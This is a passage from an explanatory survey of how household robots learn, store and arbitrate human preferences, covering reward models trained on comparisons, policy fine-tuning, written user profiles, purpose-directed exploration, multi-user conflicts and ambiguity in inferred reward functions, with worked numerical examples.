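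Reading code is also a poor way to notice what is missing from it. A reward for scratching an itch can look sensible but set no limit on force, and the reader has to think of force unprompted. Most users can't read Python anyway. Showing them a few arrangements that the drives would accept might be a better check, especially if one arrangement has a green apple beside a red one.

Writing the purpose as a single list also discards the robot's uncertainty, as happened when the arm that people taught by pushing kept only its best estimate. The robot could instead keep a list for each likely purpose, along with that purpose's probability, but the objective would be longer and harder to read.

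Some preferences may not fit into a formula. The two raters agreed fairly well on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83), but less on whether it had moved naturally (0.54). A user who wants the fruit bowl to "look nice" may recognise a good arrangement but be unable to tell the alignment engine what makes it good.

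## Storing preferences in reward models, policies and memory

A user who can't explain what makes a fruit bowl look nice can usually still say which of two bowls looks nicer. A reward model, a neural network trained on human judgements to predict how good a behaviour is, can learn from such choices without anyone writing a formula. A robot can also store a preference in the weights of its policy, where it shapes movement directly, or in written notes that the robot consults before each task. Where the preference is stored affects how much feedback the robot needs and how easily a user can find and remove the preference later.

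### From comparisons to a reward model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots on tasks whose reward function the robots never saw. Their method runs three processes at once:

1. The robot acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the robot's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't compare them.
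3. The reward model adjusts its weights to fit the answers so far.

The third process minimises this loss:

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{(A,B)} \Big[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\Big]$$

Here $\mu_A$ is 1 if the person chose clip $A$, 0 if they chose $B$, and one half if they called the clips equal. $\mu_B$ is $1-\mu_A$. The system discards pairs that the person couldn't compare. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probabilities from each clip's total predicted reward.

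Suppose the model predicts a total reward of 1.0 for a clip in which the robot puts a green apple beside a green pear, and 0.2 for one in which it puts the green apple beside a red apple. The model then gives a probability of 0.69 that the user will prefer the first clip. The loss is 0.37 if the user prefers the first clip and 1.17 if the user prefers the second, and in the second case the gradient on the predicted rewards is more than twice as large. To limit the effect of mistaken answers, Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the model never gives either answer a probability below 5%.

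This reward model has no list of features to choose from, so it can learn things nobody thought to define, but it needs far more answers. The fruit robot could tell "by colour" from "by type" after one or two choices because it had only two purposes to consider. Christiano and colleagues collected 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks, which takes 35 to 58 minutes per task at three to five seconds per answer. About an hour of feedback also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour that is hard to specify with a handwritten reward.

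A single reward network gives no measure of its own uncertainty, so "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained several on different samples of people's answers and asked about the clips on which the networks' predictions differed most. These differences are a crude substitute for a probability distribution over reward functions, and choosing clips this way made learning worse on some tasks. The paper also kept collecting answers throughout training, because a policy can otherwise exploit the reward model's mistakes.

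### General reward models for robots

Few households would answer 700 questions about every chore, so developers have trained vision-language models to judge many tasks on many robots. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduced one that scores a video against its instruction, from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Most recordings of robots show successes, so the researchers created examples of failure by cutting videos short or changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success if that was the instruction, but only partial progress if the instruction was "place pepper in the shelf".

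They trained the model on about 45,000 examples and tested it on 2,831 others that people had checked. Its scores were wrong by 0.665 points on average, the lowest error of 22 models. GPT-5 mini came close, at 0.691, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained for robotics, had an error of 0.906. These rivals date from 2025. Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real arm, with 20 trials per result:

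| Source of the reward | Toy monkey moved onto a towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

An average error of two thirds of a point is therefore small enough to train a robot, though a person still does it better.

Failed attempts are hard to score because progress can rise and fall, but they are easy to rank below successes. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used such rankings to train a model on over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. The model predicts progress and which of two attempts better fulfils the instruction. The researchers made the comparisons without new human labels by pairing successes with failures, pairing attempts at different tasks, and running parts of successful videos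 backwards.

On new robots and scenes, Robometer's ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts had a correlation of 0.64 with the correct order, compared with 0.50 for the smaller RoboReward model. If there are no ties, Robometer ordered 82% of pairs correctly and RoboReward 75%. A version of Robometer trained only to predict progress reached 0.31. Adding comparisons to the training raised this to 0.54, and adding failed recordings raised it to 0.64. In one real-robot task, reinforcement learning with Robometer raised success from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. RoboReward reached 55%, partly because it often gave the maximum score for moving the wrong object.

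*Robometer* calls these comparisons "preferences", but the preferred attempt is the one that does the task better. Neither model stores a particular user's taste, which can enter only through the instruction. If the instruction is "Sort the fruit by colour", a good reward model should give a low score to fruit sorted by type. If it is only "Sort the fruit", the score may depend on which arrangement was more common in training. To teach such a model how a household likes its fruit sorted, somebody has to write the preference down or supply more comparisons. Comparisons may be the better format, since *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports that they match human preferences more closely than single scores do.

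### Training the policy directly

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers can adjust its weights with a reward model and reinforcement learning, but *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this two-stage method slow and unstable in language models. Direct preference optimisation leaves out the reward model. Given a preferred attempt $\xi^+$ and a rejected one $\xi^-$, it minimises

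$$-\log \sigma\left(\kappa\left[\log\frac{\pi(\xi^+)}{\pi_0(\xi^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(\xi^-)}{\pi_0(\xi^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of an attempt under the policy in training, $\pi_0$ is its probability under a frozen copy from before training, $\kappa$ sets how closely the policy stays to that copy, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the change in an attempt's log-probability in place of its reward. Training makes the preferred attempt more likely relative to the rejected one.

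The method was developed for language models, which can write two answers to the same prompt. It needs adapting for robots partly because a robot that has knocked over a glass can't go back and try something else. What the policy learns depends on who chose the pairs. In *STARE-VLA* (2025), the preferred attempts are successes and the rejected ones are failures, so the policy learns to execute tasks better but not what a user likes.

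The company Physical Intelligence combines trial and error with human corrections. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe the method, called RECAP:

1. The robot attempts a task many times, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert operator takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
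3. The system marks each action as "positive" if it improved on that prediction by more than a set threshold, and "negative" otherwise. It marks all human corrections as positive.
4. The policy trains on everything, with these marks as part of its input. When the robot works, the system gives it the "positive" mark, which calls up the better behaviour.

Suppose the network predicts that 100 steps remain, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The robot has made 20 steps of progress in ten, so its action has an advantage of 10. If the robot dropped the portafilter, the prediction would rise and the action would have a negative advantage.

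This practice more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate in making espresso and folding varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. These are mainly gains in execution, because the reward counts only success and speed, and the corrections came from trained operators. The reward deducts a point for every step, so it would penalize the robot for handling a ripe pear slowly even if the user wanted it to.

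One experiment came closer to teaching a purpose. The researchers counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar was centred and faced up, and they laid the shirt out in a way that often led the robot to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time without any corrections or new demonstrations. A household could have this kind of preference, but 1,200 attempts, at up to 200 seconds each, could take 67 hours, and someone has to judge each one.

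### Doing the task and doing it the user's way

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured these two things separately in simulation. The benchmark's 37 preferences cover how the arm moves (such as keeping away from an object), how it performs a skill (such as picking up a mug by its handle), and which object it chooses for a user with a given profile. Each attempt receives a preference score of 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, and a failed task scores 0.

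Without extra training, π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, completed 97.5% of tasks with a movement preference and all tasks with a skill preference, but its preference scores were only 24% and 25%. A robot that finished every task and always received the second-lowest score would also get 25%, so π0.5 was doing the tasks, but mostly not in the way the user wanted. It scored 19% when the preference changed which object to choose.

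Demonstrations helped a great deal, but the way the researchers combined them with ordinary training mattered.

| Training data | Ordinary tasks completed | Preference score | Score when the preference is part of the request's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference demonstrations only | Not tested | 82% | 43% |
| Ordinary tasks first, then preferences | 52% | 75% | 68% |
| Both mixed together | 91% | 84% | 70% |

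The last column includes requests that only hint at the preference, such as a remark that a mug has just come out of the microwave, which means the robot should hold it by the handle. Training on preferences after ordinary tasks made the robot much worse at the ordinary tasks. A home robot would also learn its users' preferences after ordinary tasks, so its developer would need to keep mixing in the older data. With mixed data, the robot scored 66% on movement preferences, compared with 85% when it trained only on preferences.

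When the researchers rearranged the scene, the preference-only version's score fell from 82% to 28%. Demonstrations in more varied layouts helped more than extra demonstrations in the same few. Adding demonstrations of the same task without the preference also helped, probably because they let the policy separate the preference from the rest of the task.

### Written notes about the user

If a preference can be put into words, a robot may not need training. *TidyBot* (2023) gave a language model examples of where a user had put things. In one case, dried figs and macadamia nuts go in a plastic box, vinegar and peanut oil on the middle rack, and a protein bar and a chocolate bar on the shelf. The model summarises the examples as general rules and uses them to place objects that weren't in the examples, so almonds would presumably go in the plastic box.

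A handful of examples is enough because the language model has already learned how people group things. It can still write the wrong rule if the examples fit more than one, as in the banana kitchen, but a user can read the rule and correct it. Other systems store more abstract ideas. *PARAssist* (2026) describes one that represents chores by concepts such as "fragile objects" and uses the owner's past feedback to predict how a new chore should be handled.

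*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) gives a robot arm a separate written profile for each user. When a user makes a request such as "Make me a sandwich", a planner reads that user's profile and divides the job into subtasks for a vision-language-action model, whose weights never change. The planner is instructed to save lasting preferences in the profile and keep temporary wishes in the current conversation. If a user changes or withdraws a preference, the system replaces or deletes the entry.

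| Test on the real arm | Correct subtasks |
|---|---|
| Sandwich, with the recipe in the request | 24 of 24 |
| Sandwich, with the preference recalled after a restart | 24 of 24 |
| Sandwich, after the user changed the preference | 20 of 24 |
| Packing a bag, with no habits stored | 16 of 20 |
| Packing a bag, with one user's habits stored | 16 of 16 |
| Packing a bag, with two users' habits stored | 16 of 18 |

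The table measures whether the planner chose the right subtask, not whether the arm carried it out. The robot recalled preferences easily but followed revised ones less reliably. It also keeps notes about the scene. In one run, the robot had noted a carrot under a lid but found meat there, so it corrected the note and declined to serve the meat to a user it had recorded as vegetarian.

These tests took place in a laboratory, with short gaps between conversations. Amin and colleagues ran their robot in an unfamiliar home, where it folded laundry for more than two hours without interruption. This tested whether it could handle new clothes, but not whether it could learn how the household wanted them folded. *M2HRI* (2026) found that long-term memory significantly improved conversational robots' recall and awareness of users' preferences. Without it, the robots were still coherent within a conversation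 but impersonal.

A note also has no effect if the policy can't act on it. CarryOn's planner can leave ham out of a sandwich because that only requires choosing different subtasks. But the policy itself would have to follow a note such as "pick up mugs by the handle", and the untuned π0.5 mostly ignored such instructions. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) tries to solve this by teaching a policy a vocabulary of styles on some tasks, so that a user can ask for the same styles on others. On two new real-robot tasks, the policy followed the requested style 80% and 88% of the time before any training on those tasks, although it completed the tasks less often. *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (2025) translates a person's physical corrections into short commands and trains the policy on them. A robot could also save these commands as notes.

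### Choosing where a preference should live

| | Reward model | Policy weights | Written memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback for a new preference | Hundreds of comparisons if it starts from nothing | Many demonstrations, or hundreds of attempts | A sentence or a few examples |
| How a user can inspect it | Have it score some examples | Watch the robot | Read it |
| How a user can undo it | Retrain without the answers | Retrain, or remove an add-on | Edit or delete the entry |
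| How users stay separate | One model per person or group | One add-on per person | One profile per person |
| What it suits | Tastes people recognise but can't describe | Ways of moving | Rules and facts |

Written memory needs so little input from the user because developers have already trained the language model and the policy that interpret it. This advantage disappears when the user can't put a preference into words or the policy can't carry it out.

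Deleting a line from a profile removes one preference and leaves the others alone, but a preference stored in a network's weights can't be removed so precisely. Li and colleagues trained a policy on two preferences together and on one of them alone, then asked it to follow only the other. It completed 37.5% of the tasks and never satisfied the preference, which suggests that it hadn't stored the two separately. A developer can store what the network learns from a user in a small add-on, as Li and colleagues did, and detach it later. But this removes everything the add-on has learned, including the preferences the user wanted to keep.

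Neither a profile nor reward code guarantees what the robot will do. Users can't interpret a reward model's weights, so they can only test the model on example arrangements.

Learning each person's preferences separately is hardest when each gives little feedback. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulated 30 users who each labelled 50 or 100 clips of a walking robot as good or bad. Separate reward models had too little data to be stable, while a single model for everyone blurred conflicting preferences and tended to neglect minorities. The paper's method instead sorts users into two, three or five groups. It assigns each user to the group whose reward model best predicts their labels, retrains each group's model mainly on its members' labels, and repeats. With three or five groups, the average user and the worst-off 30% were both better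 off than under the alternatives, and this largely held with up to 28% of the labels deliberately corrupted.

This also leaves a manufacturer with fewer policies to check. Kim and colleagues give the example of powered exoskeletons, for which US medical rules require software validation and clinical evaluation, so a separate policy for every patient would be very expensive to approve. The disadvantage is that people with unusual wishes get the policy of the closest group, even if it fits them poorly. The users in the experiment were also computer programs that cared about only three things, and real households would be harder to group.

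Written profiles can keep two people's conflicting wishes separate, as long as the robot knows who is speaking. The two errors in CarryOn's test with two profiles are too few to show whether the second profile caused them. Privacy is a harder problem, and *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (2026), a systematic review, calls balancing it with deep personalisation a pivotal challenge. A profile that its owner can easily read and correct is also easy for others to read, and it may list what the owner eats, where they live and when they go out.

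## Steering exploration and settling conflicts between purposes

A robot that has stored the purpose "one colour per bowl" still needs a way to turn it into goals and practice in the kitchen where it is working. It also needs a way to choose between conflicting purposes, for example when a second user wants the bowls sorted differently.

### From a purpose to goals in one room

In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) call the first of these problems grounding. They suggest that the robot recognise the objects in front of it, pick out those that the purpose concerns, and generate arrangements that would fulfil it. In the pear kitchen, the robot would ignore the kettle, keep the three pieces of fruit and the two bowls, and find the two arrangements out of eight that satisfy "by colour". With ten pieces of fruit there would be 1,024 arrangements,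 so the robot would need to construct good ones directly instead of checking them all. Baldassarre and colleagues mention probabilistic inference, simulation and planning as possible methods, without choosing between them.

The robot then uses its goals to direct its practice. In the simplest scheme, it gets a reward of 1 whenever it observes a goal and 0 otherwise. A robot that still drops fruit at random would seldom get a reward, so it can also estimate how far it is from a goal and give itself a partial reward. If it comes across a valuable state while exploring, it can store that state as a goal and practise reaching it again.

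### One good outcome or every task of a kind

The framework has a separate objective function for each of the two users described earlier. For the one who only wants tidy bowls tonight, it is

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbf{1}(o \in G)\, R(o)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the controller's settings, $o$ is an observation the robot can bring about, and $G$ is its goal in this room. The factor $\mathbf{1}(o \in G)$ is 1 if $o$ belongs to the goal and 0 if it doesn't. $R(o)$ is the robot's competence, such as the probability that it produces $o$ within a set time.

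For the user who plans to ask for particular arrangements later, it is the average competence over the whole goal:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\; \frac{\int \mathbf{1}(o \in G)\, R(o)\, do}{\int \mathbf{1}(o \in G)\, do}$$

Suppose one controller produces the two colour-sorted arrangements of the pear kitchen 95% and 40% of the time, and another produces each 80% of the time. The first controller is better for tonight's user, by 95% to 80%, but the second is better for the user who plans ahead, because it averages 80% across the two arrangements while the first averages 67.5%.

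Baldassarre and colleagues also describe the second user's requirement as a minimum competence for every state in the goal, which an average doesn't guarantee. A controller that scores 100% on one state and 60% on another has the same average as one that scores 80% on both, but it fails if the minimum is 70%. Both formulas also treat all the outcomes in a goal as equally desirable. If the purpose included outcomes to avoid, such as dropping fruit on the floor, the second formula would reward the robot for becoming good at producing them, so a designer would have to leave them out.

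### Practising with the objects that matter

Cartoni and colleagues built their system for the user who plans ahead. Purpose-directed open-ended learning, or POEL, extends LEXA, an earlier open-ended learner with a world model that predicts the results of actions. LEXA has one policy for exploring and another that learns to reach goals given as images. POEL adds the user's purpose in five steps:

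1. The user states a purpose aloud, such as "Learn to manipulate blue objects", and speech-recognition software turns it into text.
2. An object detector lists the objects in view and their positions.
3. A language model receives the text and the list, and returns the objects that are relevant to the purpose.
4. The robot starts with its arm near one of those objects.
5. It explores to earn three equally weighted rewards. The first is for novelty, measured by how much several networks disagree about what an action will do. The second is 1 whenever the gripper is within 15 centimetres of a relevant object. The third is 1 whenever such an object is at least 5 centimetres above its starting height.

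LEXA also learns from imagined sequences of actions, so POEL includes two networks that assign the approaching and lifting rewards in imagined scenes as well as real ones.

The simulated test used 24 goals. Six were arm postures, two were to reach a cube, eight were to push one and eight were to place one in the correct box. The cube goals all used the blue or green cube, with a red one as a distraction. The comparison systems were LEXA itself and ALAN, a successor that seeks changes in its surroundings and starts with its gripper near objects. ALAN's code wasn't available, so the researchers wrote their own version based on its main ideas. They ran LEXA nine times and every other condition three times.

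POEL did better with the cube named in the purpose and worse with the other one. On postures, the systems performed about equally, with ALAN slightly behind. POEL's rewards covered only approaching and lifting, but the robot also got better at pushing the relevant cube and placing it in a box. This suggests that focusing on that cube helped the robot learn skills beyond those it was rewarded for. But lifting is a natural first step towards placing, and neither rival received a reward for it. A version that rewarded lifting any cube would have shown how much of the gain came from the purpose and how much from the lifting reward.

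POEL reduces the purpose to a list of objects. "Sort the fruit by colour" and "Sort the fruit by type" would both give a list containing the fruit and the bowls, so the robot would practise the same skills for either. This is adequate for preparation, because the user supplies the particular goal later. It would be dangerous for a purpose such as "Never touch the wine glasses", because the robot would earn rewards for picking up the glasses if the language model put them on the list.

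### Deciding which purpose comes first

A robot with several purposes needs arbitration, a way to decide which one to act on at a given moment. The simplest method is a fixed hierarchy, where the robot pursues a lower purpose only when it has satisfied those above. This suits safety rules and the shutdown instruction discussed earlier, but it works badly if the top purpose is never fully satisfied. For example, a robot that had to reach a full charge before doing anything else would spend much of its day charging.

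When purposes are compatible, the robot can pursue them together by maximising a weighted sum:

$$U = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the current situation as purpose $i$ encodes it, and $u_i$ and $w_i$ are that purpose's utility function and priority. In this later version of the framework, the motivational space combines the encoding spaces of all the robot's purposes, and $U$ assigns a single value to every point in it. The robot might then choose to sort fruit on the worktop beside its charger.

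If the purposes are incompatible, the robot has to pick one. The framework suggests a softmax rule, which gives each purpose a probability that grows with its priority and current utility:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w_i U_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\, w_j U_j)}$$

This has the same form as the noisy-rational model, but it describes the robot's choices instead of the user's. Suppose sorting the fruit has priority 5 and utility 0.4, while charging has priority 2 and utility 0.9. The products are 2.0 and 1.8. With $\beta$ at 1, the robot chooses the fruit with probability

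$$\frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0}+e^{1.8}} \approx 0.55$$

and the charger 45% of the time. With $\beta$ at 10, it would choose the fruit 88% of the time, and a fixed hierarchy that ranked by priority alone would choose it every time.

A robot that drew a new choice every few seconds would keep turning back before it reached the charger, so it should stay with each choice for a while. The rule also never gives a purpose zero probability. If the robot had a third purpose with a current utility of 0, it would still choose that one 7% of the time at $\beta = 1$. Softmax is therefore better for choosing between acceptable activities than for enforcing prohibitions.

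Baldassarre and colleagues recommend that a robot adjust its priorities, not its utilities, as circumstances change. A priority is a purpose's importance relative to other purposes, and a utility is the value of an outcome within a purpose. Suppose sorted fruit has a utility of 1, half-sorted fruit 0.5 and fruit on the floor −1. Doubling the priority makes the whole purpose count for more and preserves these proportions. Adding 1 to each utility would also make sorting more attractive, but fruit on the floor would then have a utility of 0, so the robot would no longer try to avoid it.

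### The battery and the visitor

The earlier hypothetical example of a robot that visits someone during the day shows how both priorities and utilities can require correction. The robot has a need to keep its battery charged, with priority 2, and a mission to be near a smiling person in the daytime, which the user gives priority 10. Charging becomes more valuable as the battery runs down.

By day, the robot keeps visiting and risks running out of power. At night, the mission has neutral utility and priority zero, so only the battery matters. The robot usually goes straight to the charger, but none of its purposes penalizes disturbing the sleeping person, and on one trip it happens to pass close enough to disturb them.

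The user lowers the mission's priority from 10 to 5, which gives the battery more influence and settles the conflict between the two purposes. The user also adds a negative utility for approaching people at night to correct the mission, which had left out something they cared about. In the revised scenario, the robot visits people by day, recharges when it has to, and leaves them alone after dark. The penalty works only if the mission keeps a positive priority at night, since a priority of zero would cancel it.

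The new numbers may not protect the battery well enough. If both utilities range from 0 to 1, the product for charging is at most 2, so a robot that always chose the larger product would recharge only when the utility of a visit was below 0.4, up from 0.2 before the change. A rule that puts charging first whenever the battery falls below a set level would be safer than either priority.

### Priorities given in words

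Users are unlikely to type numbers, but they might tell the robot to put privacy first. A language model would then have to apply that instruction in each new situation. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models used in robotics, most of them small, on 8,707 generated household scenes. In one scene, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crying against the wall. The robot could clean up the water or comfort her.

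When left to choose, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the instruction named the value they already favoured, they picked an action that served it 65 to 80% of the time. When it named a different value, they did so only 13 to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for random choice. Many had not recognised which value each action served, but even when they had, they picked correctly in only 16 to 29% of these cases. Fine-tuning one small model on the scenes raised its score in such cases from 18% to 78%.

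Larger models may follow explicit household rules much better. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven well-known models, most of them current, on a simulated household robot. In 11 episodes, they reversed a stated custom, such as serving elders before children. Of the 57 attempts that had succeeded under the original customs, 56 also succeeded under the reversed ones. A rule about who eats first is easier to apply than "put privacy first", which requires the robot to work out which action protects privacy. A user who wants a priority respected should probably state it as concretely as possible.

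### Adding up what several users want

Suppose one housemate wants the fruit in the kitchen sorted by colour, another wants it sorted by type, and no arrangement satisfies both. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends assistance games to cases like this, with a robot that maximises the sum of several people's payoffs. If each housemate values their own arrangement at 1, the two arrangements tie. If one cares twice as much, the robot should follow that person, which gives both housemates a reason to exaggerate how much they care.

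Averaging has the same weakness. In *MAP*, Lee, Choi and Mutlu (2025) give the example of one person who sets a ceiling of 70°F for a shared room and another who prefers 80°F. A robot that averaged the two would choose 75°F, which breaks the first person's limit and still leaves the second too cold. The second could get 80°F by asking for 90°F. Using a different formula doesn't remove the problem. Gibbard's theorem, a result in social choice theory, shows that in any procedure that doesn't use chance and can produce three or more outcomes, either one person dictates the result or somebody can sometimes gain by acting strategically.

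In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem for households where people do some of the work themselves. Someone who demonstrates a false preference then has to accept the results of acting on it. Suppose a housemate who misleads the robot gains 0.3 on each evening the robot sorts the fruit, but loses 0.5 on each evening they sort it themselves in a way they dislike. Over ten evenings, misleading the robot benefits them only if they sort the fruit three times or fewer. When people get a large enough share of the reward through their own actions, the robot can learn what they want from how they work.

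Even when people are honest, their payoffs aren't necessarily comparable. Because the noisy-rational model's predictions depend only on the product of reliability and value, a careful housemate with a mild preference can produce the same evidence as a careless one with a strong preference. A robot that assumed both were equally reliable and added up its estimates of their payoffs would give the careful housemate more influence for being careful.

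### Profiles, precedence and reasons

Some smart-home systems also use separate profiles, like those in CarryOn. *PEC-Home* (2026) describes systems in which a language model selects the relevant user's history for each command. These systems can also keep two sets of preferences per person for different conditions in the home. Separate profiles are enough when people want different things at different times, but they don't settle who gets the only fruit bowl when two people want it at once.

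The robot then needs a rule for which purpose comes first. In the simulated scenarios of Lee, Choi and Mutlu, an office puts client consultations ahead of team meetings and brainstorming, a care home goes alphabetically by residents' names, and housemates settle conflicts by discussion. The researchers' system uses several language-model agents to look up each person's preferences, plan the day, explain the plan and accept corrections. Each scenario had three invented users, 60 preferences and schedule entries, and 12 conflicts. A single GPT-4 chat agent did much worse, partly because it found only about half of the entries and so missed conflicts.

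In a study of 12 people who planned for these invented users, ten thought that resolving conflicts was a good job for an AI system, since people find it draining. But seven encountered missed preferences, wrongly detected conflicts or inconsistent decisions. One complained that the system sometimes favoured them over their roommate and sometimes did the reverse, which made it hard to plan around. Taking turns would be as predictable as a fixed order, such as alphabetical, and fairer, because a fixed order would let the same person win every dispute.

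*COMMET* (2025) covers conflicts that arise when a second person tries to command a robot that is already working. A language model receives five earlier examples of the first user's preferences, with pictures, and predicts which response that user would choose. The second person's wishes seem to count only as far as the first user would allow.

Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, have the robot weigh people's reasons instead of their utilities. Their example is a robot that tests frail older adults. When a test goes wrong, the caregiver may want to repeat it and the patient may not. Each reason has a base score between 0 and 1, and supports or attacks an option. If $E$ is the total strength of an option's supporters minus that of its attackers, and $\tau$ is its own base score, its final strength is

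$$\sigma = \begin{cases} \tau + (1-\tau)\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E > 0 \\[2ex] \tau - \tau\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The caregiver argues for repeating the test because the robot sometimes measures badly and patients deserve a second chance. The patient's lack of time is an argument against repeating it. With every base score at 0.5, $E$ is 0.5 for repeating and −0.5 for not repeating, which gives strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, so the robot plans to repeat the test. Then the patient loses their balance, which supports a new argument about the risk of falling and raises that argument's strength to 0.6. For repeating, $E$ falls to 1 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The strengths become 0.495 for repeating and 0.505 for not repeating, so the robot decides not to repeat the test.

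Everyone can trace such a decision to the reasons behind it, and new reasons take effect without retraining. But the method adds up reasons, so a person who lists more of them gains influence. If the caregiver had offered a third reason at the start, the strength of repeating would have been 0.75. Civit and colleagues suggest that a future version detect attempts at manipulation. They also warn that giving more weight to a caregiver's medical arguments could improve decisions but reduce the patient's autonomy. So far they have worked through the case by calculation and have not tried the method with real patients.

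A robot can also leave the decision to the people involved. Under the standard for negotiation in *LUDIUS*, the robot offers terms each person can decline and revises them after a refusal. The fruit robot might propose sorting by colour this week and by type the next. Negotiation was one of the weakest of the 15 social skills in the benchmark. All 13 standard models also scored lowest on the set of episodes about managing several people, which includes keeping secrets and tracking who knows what as well as reconciling requests.

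| Model | Success with several people | Success across all episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 83.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 71% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65% | 76.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 63% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% | 75.9% |

The residents were simulated and each episode had one correct outcome, so real disputes are likely to be harder to settle. The people involved may disagree about what counts as fair.

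## Why a robot can infer the wrong purpose

A robot can settle a dispute between housemates fairly only if it understands what each of them wants. It can infer the wrong purpose because of a missing feature, a limit on what it can infer, or a vague request. It can also make this mistake when it has the right features and plenty of clear evidence. Whether more evidence would help depends on the cause.

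### Mistakes that more data corrects

Random slips are easy to handle because they are less likely to mislead a robot as it observes more of the user's choices. In the earlier example, a user who wants the fruit sorted by colour puts the green apple in the wrong bowl 12% of the time. After seeing one placement of the apple, the robot therefore has a 12% chance of favouring the wrong purpose. After three placements, the chance falls to 4%, because the user would have to slip at least twice. After 11, it is below 0.1%.

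Extra placements don't help if they are uninformative, as in the banana kitchen, and they mislead the robot if the user's mistakes aren't random. Suppose the user has just switched from sorting by type to sorting by colour, but out of habit still puts the green apple with the other apples 60% of the time. With $\beta$ at 2, a robot that doesn't account for habit multiplies the odds on "by type" by 7.4 each time the user does this. After ten placements, six with the apples and four with the green pear, the odds on "by type" are 55 to 1. After a hundred in the same proportion, they are more than $10^{17}$ to 1.

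### Different reward functions, the same behaviour

As in Ng and Russell's analysis, a constant reward function fits anything a user does. The noisy-rational model rules out this explanation for purposeful behaviour, because a user with nothing to gain from one choice over another would choose at random. The model does not resolve other ambiguities.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. One change to a reward function that behaviour can't reveal is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999:

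$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi$ gives each state a number, which is zero for any final state. Entering a state adds its number, discounted by $\gamma$, to the reward, and leaving the state subtracts its number. Along any path these terms cancel, except for the number of the starting state, which the user can't change.

Suppose a piece of fruit can be on the worktop, in the hand or in the bowl. The user wants it in the bowl, and the task ends when it gets there. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let $\Phi$ be 2 for the hand and 0 for the other two states.

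| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Worktop to hand | 0 | 1.8 |
| Hand to bowl | 1 | −1 |
| Keep holding | 0 | −0.2 |
| Hand back to worktop | 0 | −2 |

A person with either function would place the fruit, although the shaped function appears to describe somebody who enjoys picking fruit up and dislikes putting it in the bowl. Picking the fruit up and then placing it is worth 0.9 under both functions, since $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.8 - 0.9 \times 1$. Under the shaped function, placing fruit already in hand gives a reward of $-1$, while holding it forever gives $-0.2$ at every step, a discounted total of $-2$. A noisy-rational person would make mistakes equally often under either function.

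A robot can also misread a user's purpose when the user can't control the outcome of an action. Suppose the user drops soft pears into a bowl, and one in ten gets bruised. If a whole pear is worth 1 and a bruised one −1, each drop is worth 0.8 on average. The average is also 0.8 if a whole pear is worth 0 and a bruised one 8. The robot can't tell these two reward functions apart by watching the user drop pears, because the user never chooses between a whole pear and a bruised one.

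Both ambiguities matter only when the setting changes, because the competing reward functions rank all policies in the same order in the setting where the robot learned. If the robot uses the shaped function with a discount factor of 0.5, it loses only 0.4 in reward by holding the fruit forever but still loses 1 by placing it, so it picks up the fruit and never puts it down. A robot that had learned that bruised pears are worth 8 would squeeze every pear if it could choose between squeezing it and lowering it gently.

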